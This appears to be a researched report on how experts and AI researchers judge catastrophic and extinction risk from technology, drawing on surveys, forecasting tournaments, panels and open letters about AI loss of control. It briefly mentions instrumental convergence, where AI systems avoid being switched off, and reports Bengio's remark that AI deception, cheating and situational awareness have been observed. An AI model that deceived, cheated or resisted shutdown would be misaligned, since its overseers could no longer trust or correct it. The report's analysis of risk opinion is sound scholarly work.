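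A Swiss study published earlier the same year, Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues' *Risks and nanotechnology* (2007), had found the public more concerned than the experts, but it covered a convenience sample of only 46 experts. The American survey was sent to about 1,000 of the field's most-cited authors, and roughly 40% replied.

### Are the differences real?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Most of the studies reported lower estimates from experts, but Rowe and Wright objected that the two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. In the Portland survey, for example, men and people with more education worried less about chemicals. A panel of experts with a higher proportion of men and graduates than the public might therefore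 give lower estimates even if its members had never studied the hazard.

The belief that experts are more accurate rested largely on one 1985 study, in which Paul Slovic and his co-authors asked people to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual number of deaths per year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of lay people. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, point out that there were only 15 experts. None of them could have been a specialist in everything from mountain climbing to spray cans, and nobody had made clear to the lay groups that their ratings would be judged against the number of deaths. These experts also rated 26 of the 30 items as more dangerous than any of the lay groups did, which is the opposite of the usual result.

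Wright and Rowe later ran a fairer test with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge what people are likely to die of. The underwriters were better than students at estimating how many times more often one cause kills than another. When estimating death rates directly, both groups guessed too high, and the underwriters did no better than the students. Wright and colleagues think this is because underwriters lack feedback. An underwriter who accepts a bad risk may not find out for 20 years, whereas a weather forecaster, whose probabilities are usually excellent, finds out the next day.

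Specialists get no feedback on their judgments about unprecedented catastrophes, so their values may shape those judgments instead. Slovic (1999) argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and ideologies influence scientists' opinions about risk as they do everyone else's, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise.

### A tournament on human extinction

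The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute, it involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made and discussed predictions in four stages. Most of the long-range predictions can't be checked for decades, so the institute also paid bonuses to participants who explained their forecasts persuasively and correctly predicted what other people would say.

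The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the overall chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The next table compares superforecasters with specialists in each danger. The AI figures appear in a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters | Ratio |
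|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

In all three cases, specialists rated the danger in their own subject higher than the superforecasters did. The biological comparison is the least reliable. To avoid spreading dangerous ideas, the institute asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey, which only seven biological experts completed at the end, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

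All these numbers may also depend heavily on the format of the question. When the institute surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view.

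The tournament's results conflict less directly with the earlier surveys than they seem to. Its specialists included people who study how a technology could cause a disaster, whereas most nanotechnology researchers make or use the technology. Someone who works to prevent pandemics has different interests from someone who modifies viruses, and probably chose that career because the danger already seemed serious.

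There are signs of such a selection effect. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that often prioritizes preventing human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI alone would not obviously make someone more afraid of nuclear war. But the dangers are partly connected, because AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

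Months of argument did little to bring the two sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. That could apply to the sceptics too, since they hardly changed their views either.

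### "Somebody else's job"

Researchers can give a number in a survey even if they have never thought about the question, but interviews can show whether they think about such risks at all. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 people, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Most worked in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field.

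Many of these researchers were far more interested in how things work than in how to govern them. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about it. A computer scientist said that colleagues knew somebody would have to create laws to control what they were building, but thought of this as "somebody else's job". People with this attitude may have no opinion on whether their work is safe, which a questionnaire could easily record as a lack of concern.

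The interviewees often directed their concern at neighbouring fields. One, who had seen norms for governing DNA synthesis develop and had adopted them, was amazed that protein designers had none. Nathan and Hyams observe that the people best placed to change a technology early on may therefore be the least interested in its dangers, while those who worry about it have little influence. During the debate over recombinant DNA, some biologists had similarly worried about the research in general but not about their own experiments.

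Interviewees repeatedly mentioned career incentives. Technical work pays best, and one AI researcher described people with technical skills leaving policy work in Washington for better salaries in California. Academics were less critical of their own institutions. A senior academic who also worked in the AI industry hesitated when asked how to make the technology safer, then suggested regulating big technology companies.

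The interviewees were less possessive about self-regulation than one would expect from boundary-work theory. One biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us", and another thought self-government was the only option because nobody else had the necessary expertise. But the interviewees nearly always took self-government to mean government by scientists, and hardly anyone suggested a role for the wider public. One interviewee said biologists had concluded from the history of recombinant DNA that there had been nothing to worry about.

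Most interviewees described themselves as exceptions in a field of indifferent colleagues. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, or that the people who agree to an interview about catastrophe may be the ones who care. Fifteen interviews are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these surveys compared experts with the public. The two groups differ in knowledge, interest and selection, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three factors. Other designs separate them better.

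| Design | If knowledge explains the gap | If interest explains it | If selection explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare specialists who have the same training but different employers | Their estimates are similar | Those with more to lose give lower estimates | The result is the same as for interest |
| Question students before they choose a field, and again years later | Estimates change as they learn, wherever they work | Estimates change when their income comes to depend on the field | Estimates already differ before they choose |
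| Question the same specialists before and after a sudden change in funding | Estimates stay the same | Estimates change among those who gain or lose money | Estimates stay the same |

The toxicology and nuclear surveys used the first design, at least in part. Their results suggest that knowledge isn't the whole explanation, but leave interest and selection equally plausible. The third design would suit events like the July 2026 US ban on funding some pathogen experiments. Researchers would have to keep track of everyone they first questioned, because people who lost their grants might leave the field, and a follow-up survey of only those who stayed would miss their opinions.

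Even if a study identified why two groups' estimates differ, finding out whose is closer to the truth would require comparing predictions with events. The tournament included short-range questions partly for this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Their accuracy so far is therefore no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance of extinction.

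## What have AI researchers said collectively about misalignment and loss of control?

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and some of its members wanted to reassure the public. In 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. This change is hard to measure because people wrote and agreed to the panel findings, letters and reports in very different ways.

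### The panel of 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up the panel while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen partly for its association with the molecular biologists' meeting of 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that their situation was different. The biologists had met during a moratorium in a fast-moving field, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

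One subgroup considered the public's fears about the distant future. There was "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers would design computers more intelligent than themselves. The subgroup suggested telling outsiders about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

The chairs' interim report instead traces the fears to novelists, film-makers and futurists without answering their arguments, much as boundary-work theory would predict. Some panelists also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, and the chairs thought this would help show how likely one was. It was premature to advertise a low likelihood before anyone had done that work.

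The panel was more convincing about nearer dangers. Another subgroup warned that malicious software might one day learn about its victims and act against them in sophisticated ways, although the panel knew of no such attempts. Participants also agreed that research into verifying how complex systems would behave was valuable.

### A North American city in 2030

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a new series of reports, based at Stanford University, back to the AAAI panel. Four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the first report had sat on that panel, as had five of the report's 17 authors, including their chair, Peter Stone of the University of Texas. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

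The word "imminent" limits this claim to the near future. But a few pages later the authors made a much stronger claim, that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Their task had not required them to investigate this. The committee had asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, and the authors chose eight areas to cover, such as transport, health care and entertainment. The committee excluded military uses, as the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting had excluded biological warfare.

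The authors also warned that fear and suspicion would slow AI development or push it into secrecy, and so delay work on making it safe. That may be true, but a field protecting its autonomy would also find the argument convenient.

The reassurance relied partly on how specialised AI systems were at the time. Each application took years of research, and the authors saw no sign of a "general purpose" AI. This was a fair description in 2016, but it stopped being true long before 2030. The systems that Bengio and colleagues assessed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can write code, produce images and answer expert questions in science. The 2016 verdict may have been reasonable for the next few years, but the authors had too little evidence to extend it to 2030.

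### Principles and open letters

Four months later, in January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, hosted another meeting of researchers at Asilomar. The participants agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported, and well over a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed them. One principle calls for efforts to reduce catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact", so even a researcher who expected no impact could accept it. Another advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because there was no consensus on those limits. This was more cautious than the 2016 report, which expressed doubt that superhuman robots were possible.

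In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" but gave no estimate of how likely this was. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the leading laboratories did not pause. Scientists had observed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but the scientists who proposed it were asking colleagues to join them in stopping work that they did themselves, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter were not training such systems.

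In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much shorter statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though they had not signed the letter asking them to pause.

The statement does not mention misalignment or loss of control, so someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence of "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a serious threat, but the statement alone cannot support that claim. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, which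 gives them a reason to read the statement broadly.

### The dissenters

Critics answered the 2023 letters with joint statements. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had worked together on a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied to the pause letter within days. They objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Like the letter's signatories, they wanted regulation.

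In July 2023 the British Computer Society, a professional body, organised a letter that described AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it but, like the letters it opposed, it does not show what the rest of the field thinks.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that fears of existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anything else. If so, some warnings do not go against the interests of the people who make them. But this claim is about the effects of the warnings and does not settle whether the danger is real.

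### What people had to agree to

In October 2023, about two dozen researchers argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that there was "no fundamental reason" for AI progress to stop at human-level abilities. The paper supported this with figures, which the signed statements of that year left out. Each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Critics can check these figures and dispute the conclusions drawn from them, which they cannot do with a single sentence about priorities.

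In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed, including many who were not researchers. The statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

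The table compares these texts with two longer documents.

| Text | People behind it | What they had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of signatories | One sentence of 22 words, with no specific policy |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Tens of thousands of signatories | One sentence demanding a conditional ban |
| *Managing extreme AI risks*, October 2023 | About two dozen authors | A detailed argument |
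| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | More than 100 conference participants | A list of research priorities, which they could help to revise |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | More than 100 experts | Nothing, since a disclaimer frees them from endorsing the text |

A detailed argument contains more for potential signatories to object to, so fewer people are likely to sign it. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how many people agree with it about the danger.

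### Reports of 2025 and 2026

Francesca Rossi of IBM, then president of AAAI, chose 24 researchers to join her on a panel on the future of AI research. The panel covered 17 topics, one of which combines ethics and safety (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). It also surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students. AAAI's report (2025) described the findings as "opinions of the panel members", but Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed them to a panel of "hundreds" of researchers, apparently because it counted the survey respondents.

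Gizmodo's headline refers to doubts that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most cognitive work. Such doubts are a reason to expect loss of control later rather than sooner, but they have little bearing on whether people could control such a system if it were built.

In April 2025 the government of Singapore hosted a meeting of researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States. An eight-member committee had drafted a list of priorities for safety research, which it revised after several rounds of comments. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control among these priorities. It calls technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safety, and leaves out research on policy. The consensus is about what to study, so a researcher who thinks loss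 of control is very unlikely could share it. The paper also argues that trust in AI gives "maximal space for innovation" and avoids a backlash, an argument that may have helped staff from competing companies to take part.

The *International AI Safety Report* began after a government summit in Britain in 2023. Its first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), found "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are". The 2026 edition adds that experts differ on whether loss of control is even plausible, but it does not give the number who hold each view. Its contributors also disagree. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology".

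Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced systems, dropping bias, privacy and copyright. Dissenters consider some of these harms among the most urgent, but because the edition's scope excludes them, their absence does not show that the contributors rank loss of control above them.

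The United Nations General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) describes its task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements" without prescribing policy. The panel could help decide whether scientists had reached the consensus that the superintelligence statement requires, although nobody has given it that job.

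The third One Hundred Year Study report appeared in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. This is still much weaker than a warning of extinction, but the first report had dismissed frightening portrayals of AI as fictional. The new panel also names cybersecurity as a major area of risk, as the AAAI subgroup had suggested in 2009.

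### The professional societies

AAAI has convened two panels on the future of AI, but neither produced an official position on catastrophic risk. The chairs wrote the 2009 report, and the 2025 panel presented its own members' views. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 19 current and former AAAI leaders published a letter in their own names on AI's benefits and risks.

The other large societies have also left the subject mostly to committees. In June 2023 the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) warned that generative AI could do significant or even catastrophic harm. It did not say whether this harm would come from misuse or loss of control. The engineering society IEEE included a chapter on the safety of superintelligence in a 2017 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, but presented the document as the opinions of committee members.

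Professional societies whose members disagree have good reason to avoid an official position. Newer organisations without a broad membership, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, have therefore organised most of the public warnings. Both exist to reduce such risks, so their statements are likely to be more alarming than a typical researcher's view. Their letters are still some evidence of opinion in the field, because well-known researchers signed them.

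### Why reassurance gave way to warning

In *Intelligence Explosion*, undated slides written about five years after the AAAI panel, Selman reported that new evidence had changed the attitude of a "good fraction" of AI researchers. In 2009 they had thought warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Since then, machines had begun to see and hear, and neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, had started to work well. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted these advances.

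His evidence showed that AI was becoming more capable, but not that it was becoming harder to control. Evidence of misbehaviour came later. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that several concerns, including deception, cheating and models' awareness of their situation, "were only theoretical until this year". If Bengio is right, signatories of the 2023 statements relied mostly on theory and the speed of progress. The 2026 reports have better evidence, but most of their authors are more restrained.

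A change of membership may explain part of the series' shift from reassurance to mild concern. None of the four panel members whom Constantin names had helped to write the 2016 report, so their different tone does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. The leadership has stayed partly the same, however. Seven people from the 2009 panel served on AAAI's 2025 panel, and AI100, the Stanford project behind the One Hundred Year Study, lists another 2009 panelist, Sheila McIlraith, as chair of its current committee.

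The recent texts also share many contributors. Bengio signed all three public statements from 2023 and 2025, chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, helped plan the Singapore meeting and contributed to AAAI's 2025 report. Russell served on the AAAI panel, helped plan the Singapore meeting and advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that worked separately.

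Incentives changed at the same time as the evidence. In his slides, Selman names commercial interest "at a scale never seen before in our field" as one cause of faster progress. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 even the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown. Selman worked at Cornell both when he helped lead the 2009 panel and when he wrote the slides, so a move to industry does not explain why he came to take the warnings more seriously.

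## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and how far can they be trusted?

Surveys are a better guide than signed statements to how common a view is in the field. In the best-known survey, more than half of the AI researchers who replied gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. In a larger one, only about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. The two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance while worrying more about another risk.

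### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent a survey to everyone it could trace who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working email addresses. This was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that point.

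Most respondents received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

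The second row has the higher median, although it should have the lower one because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The doubling also exaggerates the difference between the two groups. When many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as slightly more than half choose the higher figure. Here the share choosing the higher figure rose by only four percentage points, which could be chance.

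Nearly all respondents also had to divide 100% among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

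### Why the mean is three times the median

On the first wording, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers about unlikely events are usually lopsided like this, because nobody can go below zero but a few people can go very high. If seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 75%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is about 16%. If the highest answer were 30% instead of 75%, the mean would fall below 10% and the median would not change.

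The real answers were at least as scattered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist who quotes the median of 5% and one who quotes the mean of 16% are describing the same data, and both leave out how much the researchers disagreed. The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean is closer to what an outsider should believe if every respondent is equally likely to be right, which is a strong assumption.

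Kauk also put the first wording to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less. These answers probably reflect published writing, including earlier polls, so a chatbot's estimate does not count as independent evidence.

### The people who did not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

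A modest difference in response rates could explain why most respondents gave the worst of the five outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of every 1,000 researchers invited, about 150 replied. On this question, 58% of respondents, or 87 of the 150, gave a chance of at least 5%, and the other 63 gave a lower one. If the 1,000 were in fact evenly divided, the more worried 500 would have replied at a rate of 17.4% and the less worried 500 at 12.6%. Any larger difference would put the true median below 5%.

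Non-response could also make the field look less worried than it is. About 38% of respondents, or 57 of the 150, gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. For the true median to be 10%, 11.4% of the more worried half of the field would have to have replied, compared with 18.6% of the rest, which is a larger gap but still possible.

Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely in the invitations so that people would not choose to take part because of its subject. After a $50 reward substantially raised the response rate in a small group, they offered it to everyone. Most of the groups they compared replied at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior people were more likely to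 reply. If she is right, it matters little here, because senior and junior respondents gave similar estimates of the worst outcome.

These checks are useful, but they can't measure the opinions of people who never answered. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. If all of them would have given the worst outcome a probability below 5%, including them would lower the 58% to about 49%. Some probably left because they were busy, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias.

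Roughly 1,000 researchers with recent papers at leading venues gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, assuming that such machines are built. That is too many people to dismiss as a fringe, even if the 85% who did not respond all thought the danger negligible.

### Framing and the sponsor

Dietterich also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task would exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich's objection doesn't apply to the three versions of the extinction question, which don't include that assumption, and the version about losing control partly addresses van Erven's. But all three mention extinction, so comparing them cannot show what researchers would say if nobody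 raised the subject.

Grace and colleagues found that answers about dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In another comparison, people who were asked to name a year for a given probability reached 50% after 17 years, while people who were asked to give a probability for a given year reached it after 34. Researchers' views about extinction may be as loosely formed as their views about timing.

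The sponsors were Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. A stronger defence is that her team registered its plan in advance and published the questions and the anonymous answers, which allowed Kauk to reanalyse them. A sponsor could hardly have altered the results unnoticed, but it could still have influenced which questions researchers were asked.

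### The London survey

A team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", a question that did not mention extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk was far down the list, at 3.4%.

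That figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, slightly less than malicious use alone. The question also measures priorities, not probabilities. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might easily worry more about fake news, which is already here. False information was also the most common worry in the 2023 survey, where 86% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

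O'Donovan and colleagues criticised the 2023 survey for asking researchers to predict the future as if they had privileged access to it. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they valued the answers to their own survey for what they revealed about perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. The low ranking of existential risk in those answers is therefore not evidence that the risk is low.

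The London team also has a viewpoint, and in its paper it urges policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team designed its survey around the kind of answer it thought most important. Neither design was improper, but a reader who saw only one survey would get a misleading picture of the field.

Non-response was an even bigger problem for the London survey than for the Berkeley one. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4.3% of the 99,516 invited. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is weak evidence about the views of staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Respondents at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public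 worries too much about AI's risks, much as toxicologists in industry saw less risk in chemicals than other toxicologists did.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that, overall, 54% expected more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% expected more risks. It also noted that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Opinion may have shifted since. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, and 35% preferred a slower pace and 39% a faster one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the newer result would have been surprising in 2023.

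### Does familiarity bring concern?

In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher chances of an extremely bad outcome. Severin Field found something similar when he surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

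The arguments may persuade most people who understand them, or the only people who learn the vocabulary may be those who already find the arguments persuasive. Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 gives a little evidence on this. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and a moderator put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them, while of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

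So an hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates, which supports the idea that exposure to the arguments causes some of the concern. But Soares is an advocate, and a talk by a good sceptic might have had the opposite effect. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of around 50% before Soares spoke, ten times the figure for AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers.

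People who work on AI safety are the most familiar with the arguments, and they give much higher figures. In 2021 a researcher at the same institute polled about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. They were asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and answers ranged from 2% to 96%. The question covers more than extinction, since a pleasant future that fell far short of its potential might count. Selection bias is also an obvious problem.

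The poll's author had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a closely related outcome above 10%, but about 58% did.

In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet most respondents to the same survey gave extinction or something like it at least a 5% chance. Some may have meant that the public worries about the wrong things, but boundary-work theory would also predict that researchers take a danger more seriously when they describe it themselves than when outsiders do.

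### How the predicted dates moved

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The best way to judge how much this matters is to look at predictions that can already be partly checked against events.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent expected an even chance of human-level machines by about 2040 to 2050. The next three surveys in the table used almost identical questions, so they are easier to compare with one another.

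| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task better | Even chance that machines can do every occupation better |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years closer in little more than one, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the one before, but this probably does not explain the shift, because researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. A forecast that changes this much in response to a year of news was not based on a firm understanding of how AI develops.

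Researchers did not underestimate the pace of progress on everything. For 15 of 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 group had. The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored predictions of this kind from its 2022 tournament. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other questions about AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did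 so by less, an advantage hidden by the two groups' even score across the whole tournament. However, the four questions are nearly one test, because anyone who simply expected rapid progress in AI would have done well on all of them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. One event cannot show that either probability was wrong, but the experts who said 30% thought AI would probably not solve any of the problems within 15 years, and it solved one in about a year.

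### From speed to danger

Researchers who misjudged how fast AI would improve may still be right about how dangerous it is. The risk over any period is the chance that very capable machines arrive multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Someone in 2022 might have put the chance of such machines arriving within a century at 80% and the chance of catastrophe if they did at 6%, which makes the risk over the century 4.8%. If that person now thinks the machines are certain to arrive but hasn't changed the second estimate, the risk rises only to 6%.

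The same correction matters far more for the near future. If the chance that such machines arrive by 2035 goes from 10% to 60%, the risk by that date rises sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.6%. All these figures are invented, and the calculation keeps the 6% the same. It would be higher if fast progress left too little time to learn how to control the machines, and lower if AI helped solve that problem.

Wrong forecasts of the pace of AI progress most weaken the reassurances that relied on them, such as the One Hundred Year Study's in 2016. They do much less to weaken the argument of someone who was calm because AI seemed easy to control.

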